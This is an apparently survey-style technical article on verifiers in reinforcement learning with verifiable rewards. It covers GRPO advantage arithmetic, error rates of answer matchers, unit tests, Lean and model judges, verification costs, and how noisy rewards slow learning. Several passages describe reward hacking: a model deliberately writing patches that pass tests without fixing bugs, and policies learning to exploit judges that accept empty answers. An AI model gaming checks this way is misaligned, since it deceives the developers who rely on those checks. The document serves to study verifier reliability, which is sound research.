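# Verifier quality as a limit on online reinforcement learning for reasoning models, and what cutting verification compute does to rare failures

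## How reinforcement learning from automatic checks works, and what the checking costs

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a language model on problems whose solutions a computer can check. The model attempts each problem several times, a program or a second model marks the attempts, and training makes the attempts that passed more likely. Developers use the method for mathematics, programming and formal proof, and increasingly for agents that use software tools to complete tasks. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, traces the name to Tülu 3, an open training recipe, and the method's popularity to the DeepSeek-R1 model. Most open reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, now depend on the method.

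The verifier is the component that marks solutions. Training has no other source of information about whether a solution is right, so the verifier's mistakes carry over into what the model learns. Checking also takes time and money, which gives developers a reason to do less of it.

### The training loop

Researchers call the model being trained the policy and each complete attempt at a problem a rollout. In online reinforcement learning, the current policy generates the rollouts it learns from, so the verifier has to check new rollouts at every training step.

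Each training step begins with a batch of problems. The policy samples a group of rollouts for each problem, often eight or sixteen. The verifier gives every rollout a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The training code then turns each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better or worse the rollout scored than the rest of its group. Finally, the code adjusts the policy's weights to make the tokens (word fragments) in rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and the tokens in rollouts with a negative advantage less probable. The updated policy generates the next batch of rollouts.

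The usual algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network of about the policy's size to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the group's own average as the baseline. For rollout *i* in a group of *G*, with rewards *r*, the advantage is

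$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

When the verifier judges only the final result, every token in the rollout receives this same number. A mistake halfway through a solution that passes therefore becomes more probable, along with the rest of the solution. Two mechanisms limit how much the policy changes. Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set fraction, often 20%, of its value when the policy sampled it, and a penalty term discourages drift from a reference copy of the model.

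Take a group of eight rollouts in which two pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each passing rollout gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failing one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. That makes two strong pushes up and six weak pushes down, which sum to zero. With pass/fail rewards and a passing share *p*, the formula reduces to √((1−*p*)/*p*) for a pass and −√(*p*/(1−*p*)) for a fail, so a pass counts for more the rarer it is. A lone pass among eight gets +2.65. (Some later variants leave out the division by the standard deviation, which weakens this effect.)

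If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. The same happens when all eight pass. Li and Shi (2026) point out this limitation in *RLVP*, noting that all-fail groups are common early in training on long tasks and all-pass groups are common once the policy has nearly mastered the material.

Groups with identical rewards can waste a lot of compute. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to repair real software, using a final run of tests as the reward. In their baseline, 34.3% of groups had identical rewards, and the training code had to filter or resample them. The rollouts it kept averaged about 60 turns, and nobody can know that a group is useless until its rollouts have finished and the tests have run. One remedy is to keep sampling until the rewards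 differ. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) starts with four solutions per problem and adds more as needed, up to eight.

### What each verifier compares

An outcome verifier checks only the result of a rollout, not the working. The simplest kind is answer matching, in which a program extracts the final answer, converts it to a standard form and compares it with an answer key, using string rules, numerical tolerance or symbolic algebra.

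Unit tests check whether a program behaves as expected on chosen inputs. The reward may be all-or-nothing or, as in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, the proportion of tests passed, minus a penalty for crashes and timeouts. Coding agents, which edit an existing code base over many turns, need a more elaborate setup. In the training service described in *Sandman* (2026), the training system extracts the agent's changes, applies them to a copy of the repository in a separate sandbox and runs the tests there.

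Proof checkers such as Lean verify that a formal proof follows the rules of logic and proves the given statement. This is the strictest check in common use, but it doesn't test whether the formal statement matches the original problem, so a valid proof of a mistranslated problem still passes.

A model judge is a language model that reads the rollout and compares it with a reference answer, a list of criteria (a rubric) or only the task itself, depending on its instructions. Judges can handle work that no fixed rule covers, and developers can combine them with code checks. In *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to use tools in simulated applications, each with its own database. One reward came from a judge that read the agent's actions, another from code that compared the database before and after, and a third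 from a judge that saw both kinds of evidence. On a function-calling benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter policy scored 55.5 with the judge alone, 60.0 with code alone and 65.9 with the combination.

Process reward models are learned verifiers that score the intermediate steps of a solution. They have no answer key for these steps, so they score them using patterns learned from earlier solutions with labelled steps. GRPO can use these scores too. In *DeepSeekMath*'s version, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for the steps that end at or after it, so tokens in different parts of one rollout can have different advantages.

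### When the verdict is wrong

A false positive is an incorrect rollout that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct rollout that it rejects. The verifier reward is the score the verifier actually gives, which can differ from the true reward, the score a perfect verifier would give.

Suppose the task is to write a function that decides whether a whole number is prime, and the tests use the inputs 2, 7, 10 and 12. One rollout produces a function that returns "prime" for 2 and for every odd number. It passes all four tests, so its verifier reward is 1, but its true reward is 0 because it is wrong about 9.

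Suppose the earlier group of eight contains that function, two correct programs and five others that fail. True rewards would give the function an advantage of −0.58. When the verifier passes it, the group has three passes and the function gets +1.29, the same as the correct programs, whose advantage drops from +1.73. The error is worse if none of the eight is correct. Perfect checking would then give no training signal, but with the faulty check the odd-number shortcut is the only pass and receives +2.65, the largest advantage possible in a pass/fail group of eight. False negatives have the opposite effect. If the verifier rejects one of two correct programs, that program's advantage falls from +1.73 to −0.38, and training makes a right answer less likely.

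A developer who watches the verifier reward can't see this, because the shortcut raises that reward just as a correct program would. Gupta and Joshi observe that even the true reward involves a decision about what to count. If the aim is valid reasoning, a right answer reached through faulty steps is also a false positive, and every answer matcher will accept it.

### What a verification budget buys

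The verification budget is the compute, money or time that goes into checking rollouts. For programs, the obvious way to use it is to run more tests; one more test, on the number 9, would have caught the shortcut above. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) replaces a training set with about 100 rather similar tests per problem with one that has about 200 tests that are more varied, and reports a significantly lower false-positive rate. Because both the number and the variety of tests changed, the improvement can't be attributed to the number alone.

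Tests and proof checks can run for a very long time, so training systems set time limits. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) allows Lean 15 seconds per proof and counts anything slower as a failure. Such limits save compute, but some of the proofs they cut off are correct. In *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026) gave Lean ten minutes for each of 870 proofs that had exceeded a 60-second limit. Lean finished checking 797 of them, and 58.1% of those were valid.

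When the judge is a model, a larger one takes more compute. *DecomposeRL* (2026), which trains a model to verify factual claims, compares a judge of 32 billion parameters with eight judges of 400 million each. The run with the large judge took 240 GPU-hours. The run with the small judges took 48, plus a one-off 24 to train the judges, and produced a policy about half a point less accurate on the paper's main evaluation.

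Spending more compute on reasoning can also improve a verifier. On *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for finding errors in the steps of difficult mathematical solutions, the open model gpt-oss-20B scored 59.7 at low reasoning effort and 70.9 at high effort. Sampling many low-effort judgments from the same model did not close this gap.

Repeated voting is still popular, partly because a single verdict can be unstable. When Wang and colleagues had models judge the same 100 agent runs five times each, the reward flipped in 9.2% of cases with GPT-5.1 and in 23.7% with the open model Qwen3.5-122B. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) uses votes pessimistically, counting a proof as correct only if all eight grading passes accept it. If each pass missed a given flaw half the time, and the passes erred independently, all eight would miss it once in 256 tries. But real judges share blind spots, and Gupta and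 Joshi cite a finding that a panel of nine frontier judges carried about as much information as two independent votes. Voting also takes time. *RTLC* (2026) describes a scheme with ten candidate judgments and a final critique that needs about 13 seconds per item, even with the ten running in parallel, compared with 1.2 seconds for a plain prompt.

Finally, a budget determines how many outputs are checked thoroughly. A weak verifier, which uses little compute, can check every output, while a strong verifier, which is more reliable but uses more compute, checks only a selection. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025), a learned reward model handles most comparisons between answers and sends a strong judge only those where its uncertainty is high. Depending on the setting, about 6% to 18% of the 1,536 comparisons in each batch went to the strong judge.

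### Measured costs

A strong judge can be cheap. Wang and colleagues paid about $1.80 per training step to have GPT-5 judge up to 1,024 rollouts, less than a fifth of a cent each. At that rate, judging each of their longest runs, of 96 steps, would have cost around $170. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) reports a more expensive case, in which Claude Sonnet 5 cost $10.70 to $27.20 per 1,000 items to find the earliest wrong step in a task, with a median wait of 7 to 10 seconds. A small trained scorer rated the steps for $0.06 to $0.73 per 1,000 items, with a wait of about a third of a second. Judging can be slower still when the material is bulky. In *CogEvol* (2026), where a vision-language model marks generated web pages, judge calls average 33 to 38 seconds for pages from a 4-billion-parameter policy and 60 to 63 seconds for pages from a 27-billion-parameter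 one.

Time on accelerators, the specialised chips that run the models, is often the larger expense. Milikic and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter prover on eight H100 GPUs while Lean, which runs on ordinary processors, checked 1,024 proofs per step. The GPUs were idle for about 7 minutes of each 17.5-minute step. More processors would hardly have helped, since going from 64 to 96 parallel Lean workers in a separate test raised throughput by less than 1%, probably because a batch isn't finished until its slowest proofs are checked. Slow checks also delay training on code. *RollPacker* (2025) found that long sandbox runs, which earned no reward, stretched the scoring stage to nearly 22% of training time.

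Judge models use accelerators that could otherwise run training. In *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), adding a judge lengthened training from 8.8 hours on four GPUs to 11.7 hours on five. The paper reports this as a 33% increase in elapsed time, but GPU-hours rose by about 66%.

The share of compute spent on checking depends heavily on the task. *JURY-RL* (2026) checks only the most common answer among the rollouts for each question, 128 questions at a time. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) uses a judge to score every rollout against about a dozen rubric criteria, which takes 5,888 calls per step. *Dockerless* (2026) trains coding agents with a verifier that explores the repository before scoring a change.

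| Set-up | Checking time | Total time | Share spent on checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean on one answer per question (*JURY-RL*, early in training) | 200 s per step | 300 s | 67% |
| Rubric judge on every rollout (*Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*) | 60 s per step | 115 s | 52% |
| 72-billion-parameter judge on one answer per question (*JURY-RL*) | 80 s per step | 180 s | 44% |
| Lean on every rollout (Milikic and colleagues) | 420 s per step | 1,050 s | 40% |
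| Repository-exploring verifier (*Dockerless*) | up to 180 s per rollout | about 2,490 s | 7% |

The coding agent in the last row works for 38 minutes on average, so simplifying even an elaborate check would save almost no time. The incentive to reduce checking is strongest where rollouts are short and checks are slow. Engineering can reduce some of the delay. *JURY-RL* stores earlier verdicts, so its overhead shrinks as training goes on, and many systems score finished rollouts while others are still running. Larger projects can also buy more hardware. Milikic and colleagues, who worked on a shared university cluster, mention another prover project that used 640 processor cores for checking.

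### What an average leaves out

Tail risk is the probability and severity of rare bad outcomes. A policy that fails harmlessly on 30% of tasks may have less tail risk than one that fails on 20% but deletes a user's files once in ten thousand rollouts.

A learning curve plots the mean reward over many rollouts. An event that happens once in ten thousand rollouts changes that mean by a hundredth of a percentage point, which is too little to distinguish from the normal variation between steps. If the verifier accepts the bad rollout, the curve moves up. More common losses can also be hidden when gains elsewhere offset them. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of policies trained on their own majority votes. Across three models, 21.6% of problems were lost and only 0.7% were newly learned, while the average success rate of a single attempt stayed flat or rose.

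Averages over time have a similar weakness. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, imagine a hospital whose contract allows at most 5% of an assistant's released answers to fail an automatic check, at every moment and not just over a quarter. Suppose 10% of the first thousand answers fail, then 1% of the next hundred thousand. The long-run average is 1.1%, well under the limit, but the hospital was in breach from the first week, and a hundred patients' questions had received bad answers before the failure rate fell.

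## How often verifiers err, and in which direction

A verifier's false-positive rate is the share of wrong rollouts it accepts, and its false-negative rate is the share of correct rollouts it rejects. Many studies report precision and recall instead. Recall is the share of correct rollouts that the verifier accepts, so a recall of 86% means a false-negative rate of 14%. Precision is the share of accepted rollouts that are correct. Unlike the other three measures, it also depends on the share of all rollouts that are correct.

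Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the direction of a verifier's errors depends more on what it checks and who built it than on its family. The primary studies mostly support this, but they measure such different things that their percentages are hard to compare.

### Answer matchers

Answer matchers rarely accept wrong answers but often reject correct ones. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular matchers on a reasoning model's answers to problems from four mathematical training sets, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard. All three had a precision above 99%. Their recall averaged 86% and fell to 78% on a particularly challenging set, because hand-written rules cover only some of the forms a correct answer can take. For example, a matcher may fail to match 180 minutes with 3 hours. On general science questions, where answers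 vary more, recall was below 60%.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) rechecked 226,000 answers that a matcher had rejected and found that 38.5%, about 87,000, were correct. This is a share of the rejections, not a false-negative rate (the share of correct answers that were rejected), although the paper's abstract reads as if it were the latter. The team had sampled four answers to each of about 250,000 problems, so the false-negative rate was roughly 10%. Gupta and Joshi report a similar rate, 10.4%, for a matcher on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, where the matcher accepted no wrong answers. In the *TinyV* data, the most common cause of wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the answer key, followed by formatting.

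Studies like these need a person or a model to decide which answers are correct. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, avoided this by starting from the answer key. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their value, such as adding a final full stop, and gave the rewrites to four matchers. Any rejection of such a rewrite must be a mistake. The audit collected 307,420 verdicts, and the share of equivalent answers that a matcher accepted ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. The lowest figure came from a widely used open-source library in a non-default configuration. The library's default configuration accepted 79.9%, and the two configurations disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs.

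In the default configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, so the matcher could accept an expression but reject it when a full stop was added. Another matcher crashed or timed out on 12.7% of correct answers but accepted the rest.

The same matcher produced false positives because it allowed a relative error of 0.01%, which is the difference between 10,000 and 10,001. It accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more, and none when the reference was smaller. The average over all sizes was 16%. Researchers call this kind of error systematic because it depends on what the rollout contains. A random error would be equally likely for any wrong answer.

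Xin's audit shows that a matcher's set-up, which papers rarely report, can matter more than the choice of library. Its percentages don't measure how many correct rollouts a training run loses, because real models don't produce these variants equally often. Xin also invented 2,000 of the reference answers to cover rare notation, and without them the range narrows to 57.5–88.3%.

Errors can also come from the answer key. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that collected model answers marked wrong to use as deliberately bad labels. Of these, 16.4% were correct but had been marked wrong because the key was incomplete or the matcher had failed.

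### Unit tests

Short test suites err mostly by accepting wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi report that models' pass rates on HumanEval, a popular set of small programming tasks, fell by up to 28.9% when the tasks had 80 times as many tests.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined repairs to real software. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug reports from open-source projects, each with the fix that the developers eventually wrote. Rajan had a model write patches intended to pass the tests without fixing the bug, ran them, and compared their behaviour with that of the real fix. Claude Sonnet 4 got a wrong patch past the tests on 22.4% of 49 tasks. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8%, or 32.0% when Rajan withheld the excerpt of the real fix that the attacker otherwise saw. (The survey's figure of 28.5% comes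 from an earlier version of the paper, which had counted some tasks where the only passing patch was the correct fix.)

Attack figures describe what a determined adversary can get past the tests. Rajan's study of training data is more informative about ordinary rollouts, which aren't deliberate attempts to fool the tests. It covered 873 patches that had passed their tests and that developers had then used to train an open coding agent. Of these, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference fix in a case that the bug report described. Many of the differences were harmless, such as a change in ordering. A model reviewer, whose verdicts no human checked, judged 6.9% of the patches to be wrong, compared with 5.4% and 2.3% in two other training sets.

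Other researchers report far higher error rates. In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote new tests for 4,487 patches that frontier models had submitted to five coding benchmarks and that had passed, and concluded that 34.4% violated a requirement of the task. On DeepSWE, a benchmark that both papers cover, the *TESTJACK* figure is 43.5% and Rajan's is 0.9%. The models and patches differed, but much of the gap probably comes from what each paper counts as wrong. In Rajan's sample, 40% of the passing patches departed from the reference on some stated requirement, but Rajan counted a patch as wrong only if three model reviews judged it wrong, which excluded nearly all of them. *TESTJACK* counts a patch as wrong if it fails one new test, provided that the reference solution passes the test and a reviewing model considers it fair. The error rate of a test suite therefore depends heavily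 on how strictly one reads the task description.

Tests written by people can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a review of tasks that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of the reviewed tasks had tests that rejected working solutions. Tasks that models often fail will have more bad tests than the benchmark as a whole, but even if every other task were sound, about 16% of the benchmark would have such tests.

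When a model writes the tests, the main problem becomes the rejection of correct patches. Rajan asked a model for tests that would block known wrong patches, and 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result failed on the correct fix. Some had a wrong import path, and at least one asserted the opposite of the documented behaviour. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) measures model-written tests against 82,579 candidate patches for 619 tasks. The configuration that caught the most wrong patches rejected 88.57% of them, but it accepted only 50.20% of the correct ones.

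To filter out faulty tests, Rajan discarded any that the reference fix failed, then used a model judge to assess whether the remaining tests blocked the wrong patches. The judge approved the tests in 42 cases, but running them showed that they blocked the wrong patches in only 26 of those.

### Formal proofs

Because a proof checker certifies only the formal statement, most errors arise when someone translates the original problem into that statement. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on five sets of Lean problems and their published variants, about 10,000 problems in all, and got 4,833 warnings. Some warnings are false alarms and the variants overlap, so this total is not a count of errors. In 398 cases, the checks produced mechanical proof of a defect. Half of these came from one benchmark that declared its statements as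 axioms, which lets a prover cite a statement as its own proof.

Translation errors can make a statement easier to prove or impossible to prove. If the formal version drops a condition on the answer or half of a two-part question, it becomes easier to prove, and a proof of it is a false positive for the original problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues mention an AI system that resolved one of Paul Erdős's problems in a weaker form than he had intended. Other mistranslations make a statement false. Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers, so a formula that is true on paper can be false in Lean without any warning. The team corrected 20 defective statements that no prover could have proved. One prover then solved three of the corrected versions, and another solved two. In training, every group of attempts at an uncorrected statement like these would fail and give no signal.

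The software around the checker can also fail. A bug in older versions of Lean let through proofs that had skipped the normal check, and at least three of the proofs published for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained with reinforcement learning, passed because of it.

### Model judges

Model judges tend to err towards accepting answers. On MATH-500, where the answer matcher had no false positives, Gupta and Joshi report that a model judge accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones. Some judges also accept responses with no content, at average rates ranging from 6.0% for OpenAI's o1 to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B. These models are now old, but larger judges were not reliably better than smaller ones at rejecting such responses, and a policy can learn to exploit this weakness during training.

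One exception in the survey is AceMath-7B-RM, a learned reward model for mathematics that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. However, the wrong answers in that test were made by corrupting correct ones, so they may have been easier to spot than a policy's real mistakes.

A judge does less damage when it sees only some of the answers. Huang and colleagues used small judges to check only the answers that an answer matcher had rejected. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model did poorly on these, with a precision of 79% and a recall of 59%. But most answers never reached the judge, and a combination of this kind raised overall recall by about three points while precision stayed above 98%.

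For agents, the evidence a judge sees matters more than the model behind it. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) compared five judging systems on 100 runs of a personal-assistant agent, for which people had labelled 2,586 criteria as met or unmet. It scored each system by F1, which combines precision and recall in spotting unmet criteria and is 1 for a perfect judge. With the same underlying model, a judge that read only the agent's final response scored 0.65. One that could inspect the resulting files and data scored 0.92, and the paper's own system, which also examined the record of the agent's actions, scored 0.96. A judge that sees only the response may have to rely on the agent's claim that the work is done.

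### Why a fixed audit understates the problem

Nearly all these rates come from a fixed collection of outputs, but during training the policy changes, and its mistakes change with it. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models judge one another's solutions without an answer key. On mathematics, one judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from the weak Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tend to contradict themselves, which a judge can notice. A strong model that makes an early mistake usually reasons consistently from it, so the result looks like a good solution.

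The opposite error, rejecting a correct solution, is more common on hard problems. Gupta and Joshi, citing the same experiments, report that judges rejected 49.0% of correct solutions in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. Zhou and colleagues noticed that judges often work out their own answer for comparison, and that answer is more often wrong on hard problems. These results only suggest what happens in reinforcement learning, because an answer key should reduce this problem and the study compared different models instead of following one policy through training.

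Direct measurements are scarce, but some exist. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which a weak judge scored medical answers against a rubric. Among the criteria for which the policy newly gained credit, the share credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend. For answer matchers, Huang and colleagues found lower recall on the outputs of stronger models, which solve harder problems with more complicated answers. Xu and colleagues followed false negatives through training on difficult questions and found that they made up about 20% of rollouts on average. By the end, about half of all the training questions had produced at least one. (That last number is cumulative and can only rise, so it doesn't show that the matcher was getting worse.)

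Training also exposes faults that inspection misses. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a system trained on a large collection of task environments. Its developers audited the environments before training but still had to merge 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run. Some fixes were for environments that leaked the answer, and others were for tasks that had been broken from the start.

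Another reason for caution is that errors cluster. One might hope that a few mistaken verdicts in a group of eight would average out. This works only if the mistakes are independent. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured the correlation of matcher errors in 24,998 groups of eight answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found it to be 0.53. A standard formula from survey statistics converts a correlation *ρ* among *k* items into an equivalent number of independent ones:

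$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho} = \frac{8}{1 + 7 \times 0.53} \approx 1.7$$

If a matcher can't parse a certain kind of fraction, it will probably reject every correct answer in the group, and the whole problem drops out of training. The correlation was strong for fractions, square roots and intervals and close to zero for answers with units. Some of the correlation may arise because a hard question is hard for all eight rollouts, and Xin did not separate out this effect.

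The same formula gives the earlier finding that nine judges were worth about two independent votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using questions with 100 human labels each. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so even an infinitely large panel would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. On the main dataset, the majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%, while a majority of independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent, and a unanimous verdict was right only 90.9% of the time. Kohli found similar dependence when judges chose between two chatbot answers, but nobody has yet repeated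 the measurement on rewards in a training run.

### When correct rollouts are rare

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct rollouts and 10% of wrong ones, and the problems are so hard that only 1% of rollouts are correct. Out of 10,000 rollouts, 100 are correct and 90 of those pass. Of the 9,900 wrong ones, 990 pass. Only about 8% of the 1,080 rewarded rollouts are therefore correct. On problems that the policy solves half the time, 90% of the rollouts rewarded by the same verifier would be correct.

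The effect on groups is just as large. If rollouts are independent, a group of eight contains a correct one only 7.7% of the time, so with a perfect verifier more than nine groups in ten would give no training signal. The imperfect verifier passes at least one rollout in 60% of groups, but in 88% of those groups none of the eight rollouts is correct.

The table shows the same calculation for some of the error rates above. It uses the same rates for hard problems, which is optimistic given what Zhou and colleagues found.

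| Verifier | Wrong accepted | Correct rejected | Rewards that are correct, if half of rollouts are | Rewards that are correct, if 1% of rollouts are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 10% | 10% | 90% | 8% |
| Model judge on MATH-500 (Gupta and Joshi) | 33.6% | 16.2% | 71% | 2% |
| Model-written tests (*SWEPatchTest*) | 11.4% | 49.8% | 81% | 4% |
| AceMath-7B-RM (Gupta and Joshi) | 2.0% | 39.2% | 97% | 23% |
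| Answer matcher on MATH-500 (Gupta and Joshi) | 0% | 10.4% | 100% | 100% |

On hard problems, the share of a verifier's rewards that go to correct rollouts depends mainly on its false-positive rate. If the example verifier accepted every correct rollout instead of 90%, that share would rise only from 8.3% to 9.2%. If it still accepted 90%, it would have to cut its false-positive rate from 10% to 0.9% to bring the share to half. The matcher's 100% in the last row and final column of the table may be too high, because a test on a few hundred wrong answers can't distinguish a false-positive rate of 0% from one of 0.5%. At 0.5%, the figure would be 64%.

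Training tends to move towards hard problems as developers replace the ones the policy has mastered. A verifier can therefore pass an audit on problems of medium difficulty and still give mostly wrong rewards on the harder problems where developers want to use it.

Training does not necessarily go in the wrong direction when most of the rewarded rollouts are wrong. Researchers often summarise a verifier by Youden's J, the share of correct rollouts it accepts minus the share of wrong ones it accepts. The verifier in the example accepts 90% of correct rollouts and 10% of wrong ones, so J is 0.8 however hard the problems are. Because a correct rollout is nine times as likely to pass as a wrong one, correct rollouts receive a higher advantage on average over many groups. If the errors are random, the wrong rollouts that pass have little in common and their effects on the policy largely cancel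 out, but the effects add up if the verifier keeps accepting the same kind of wrong rollout.

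## Errors the model cannot exploit: slower learning, sometimes a lower ceiling

Random verifier errors can slow learning, so that the policy needs more training to reach a given accuracy, or they can lower the accuracy it finally reaches. A developer who spends less on checking can make up for slower learning by training for longer, but not for a lower final accuracy.

### Speed and ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted a saturating curve to training runs that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. The curve relates the pass rate *R* on held-out problems to the compute *C* spent on training:

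$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

*R*₀ is the starting pass rate and *A* is the ceiling. *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the compute at which the policy has made half of its eventual gain, and *B* sets how steeply the pass rate climbs. For an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics, many common changes to the training recipe mainly affected speed, but others moved the ceiling. For example, computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised *A* from 0.52 to 0.61. The team did not study verifier errors.

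A short run can't show whether a faulty verifier has slowed learning or lowered the ceiling. Suppose that with a perfect verifier the pass rate starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60% and reaches 40% after 1,000 GPU-hours (with *B* = 1). One faulty verifier doubles *C*<sub>mid</sub>, and another lowers the ceiling to 46.7%. After 1,000 GPU-hours, both runs have a pass rate of 33.3%. After 10,000, the slower run is at 53.3% and the run with the lower ceiling is at 44.2%.

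Most projects stop training too early to distinguish slower learning from a lower ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the plateau typically appears only late in training, after far more compute than most budgets allow. Before that point, a straight line against the logarithm of compute also fits the results well. Most experiments on verifier errors are small and short, so they measure the performance lost at a fixed budget and provide little evidence about the ceiling.

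### How J sets the direction of learning

The theory is clearer than the experiments. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the effect of random errors on GRPO from Youden's J. Take one problem that the policy solves with probability *s*. The verifier accepts a share *a* of the correct rollouts and a share *b* of the wrong ones, so *J* = *a* − *b*. The share of all rollouts that pass is

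$$q = s\,a + (1-s)\,b$$

Because rewards are 0 or 1, their mean is *q* and their standard deviation is σ = √(*q*(1−*q*)). After GRPO's normalisation, a correct rollout has an average advantage of (*a* − *q*)/σ, and a wrong one has (*b* − *q*)/σ. Subtracting the second from the first removes *q*:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{a-b}{\sigma} = \frac{J}{\sigma}$$

At a solve rate of 50%, a perfect verifier has *J* = 1 and σ = 0.5, so the gap is 2.0. If the verifier rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 10% of incorrect ones, half of the rollouts still pass, so σ stays at 0.5, but *J* falls to 0.8 and the gap to 1.6.

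The next step turns this gap into a speed. Let *p* be the probability of a wrong rollout. An update shifts the log-odds of a wrong rollout by an amount proportional to *p*(1−*p*) times the gap, and a small shift in log-odds changes *p* by *p*(1−*p*) times that shift. With η as the learning rate, the result is

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Apart from the minus sign, all the other factors on the right are positive, so the sign of *J* determines whether wrong rollouts become rarer or more common. If *J* is above zero, they become rarer. If *J* is zero, training has no average effect and the policy only drifts at random. If *J* is below zero, the verifier accepts wrong rollouts more readily than correct ones, and training makes the policy worse. Gupta and Joshi note that the same factor, one minus the sum of the two error rates, appears in other analyses of GRPO and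 in older work on reinforcement learning.

In this theory, random errors affect only how fast the model learns, as long as *J* is positive. Even in this theory, though, a problem that the policy never solves stays unsolved, because training has no correct rollout to reinforce. The equation also describes an average over very large groups and small updates, and real training varies around that average.

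A more important assumption is that the verifier accepts every kind of wrong rollout equally often. Rad and colleagues show that the most common mistake then loses probability fastest, so no single mistake dominates. This result fails when the verifier accepts one kind of mistake more often than others. *Delay, Plateau, Or Collapse* finds that systematic false negatives act much like random noise, but systematic false positives do not.

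### Hard problems, easy problems and the end of training

Rad and colleagues summarise the slowdown as 1/*J*, so a verifier with a *J* of 0.5 needs about twice as many training steps. This is accurate only when errors leave σ unchanged. On very hard or very easy problems, errors also increase σ, and the gap shrinks by much more. The table applies the formula to a perfect verifier and three others that all have a *J* of 0.8.

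| Solve rate | No errors | 10% of each kind | 20% false positives only | 20% false negatives only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.1 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 3.3 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| 99% | 10.1 | 2.6 | 9.0 | 2.0 |

False positives do more harm on hard problems, where nearly all rollouts should fail, so a few false passes greatly increase the spread of the rewards. False negatives do more harm on easy problems, where they have the same effect.

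The extreme values overstate the effect in small groups, where the gap can't grow as large, but the order is the same. In a group of eight with exactly one correct rollout, that rollout's average advantage is +2.65 with a perfect verifier, +2.12 with 20% false negatives and +1.69 with 20% false positives. In variants of GRPO that don't divide by the standard deviation, the gap is *J* at every solve rate.

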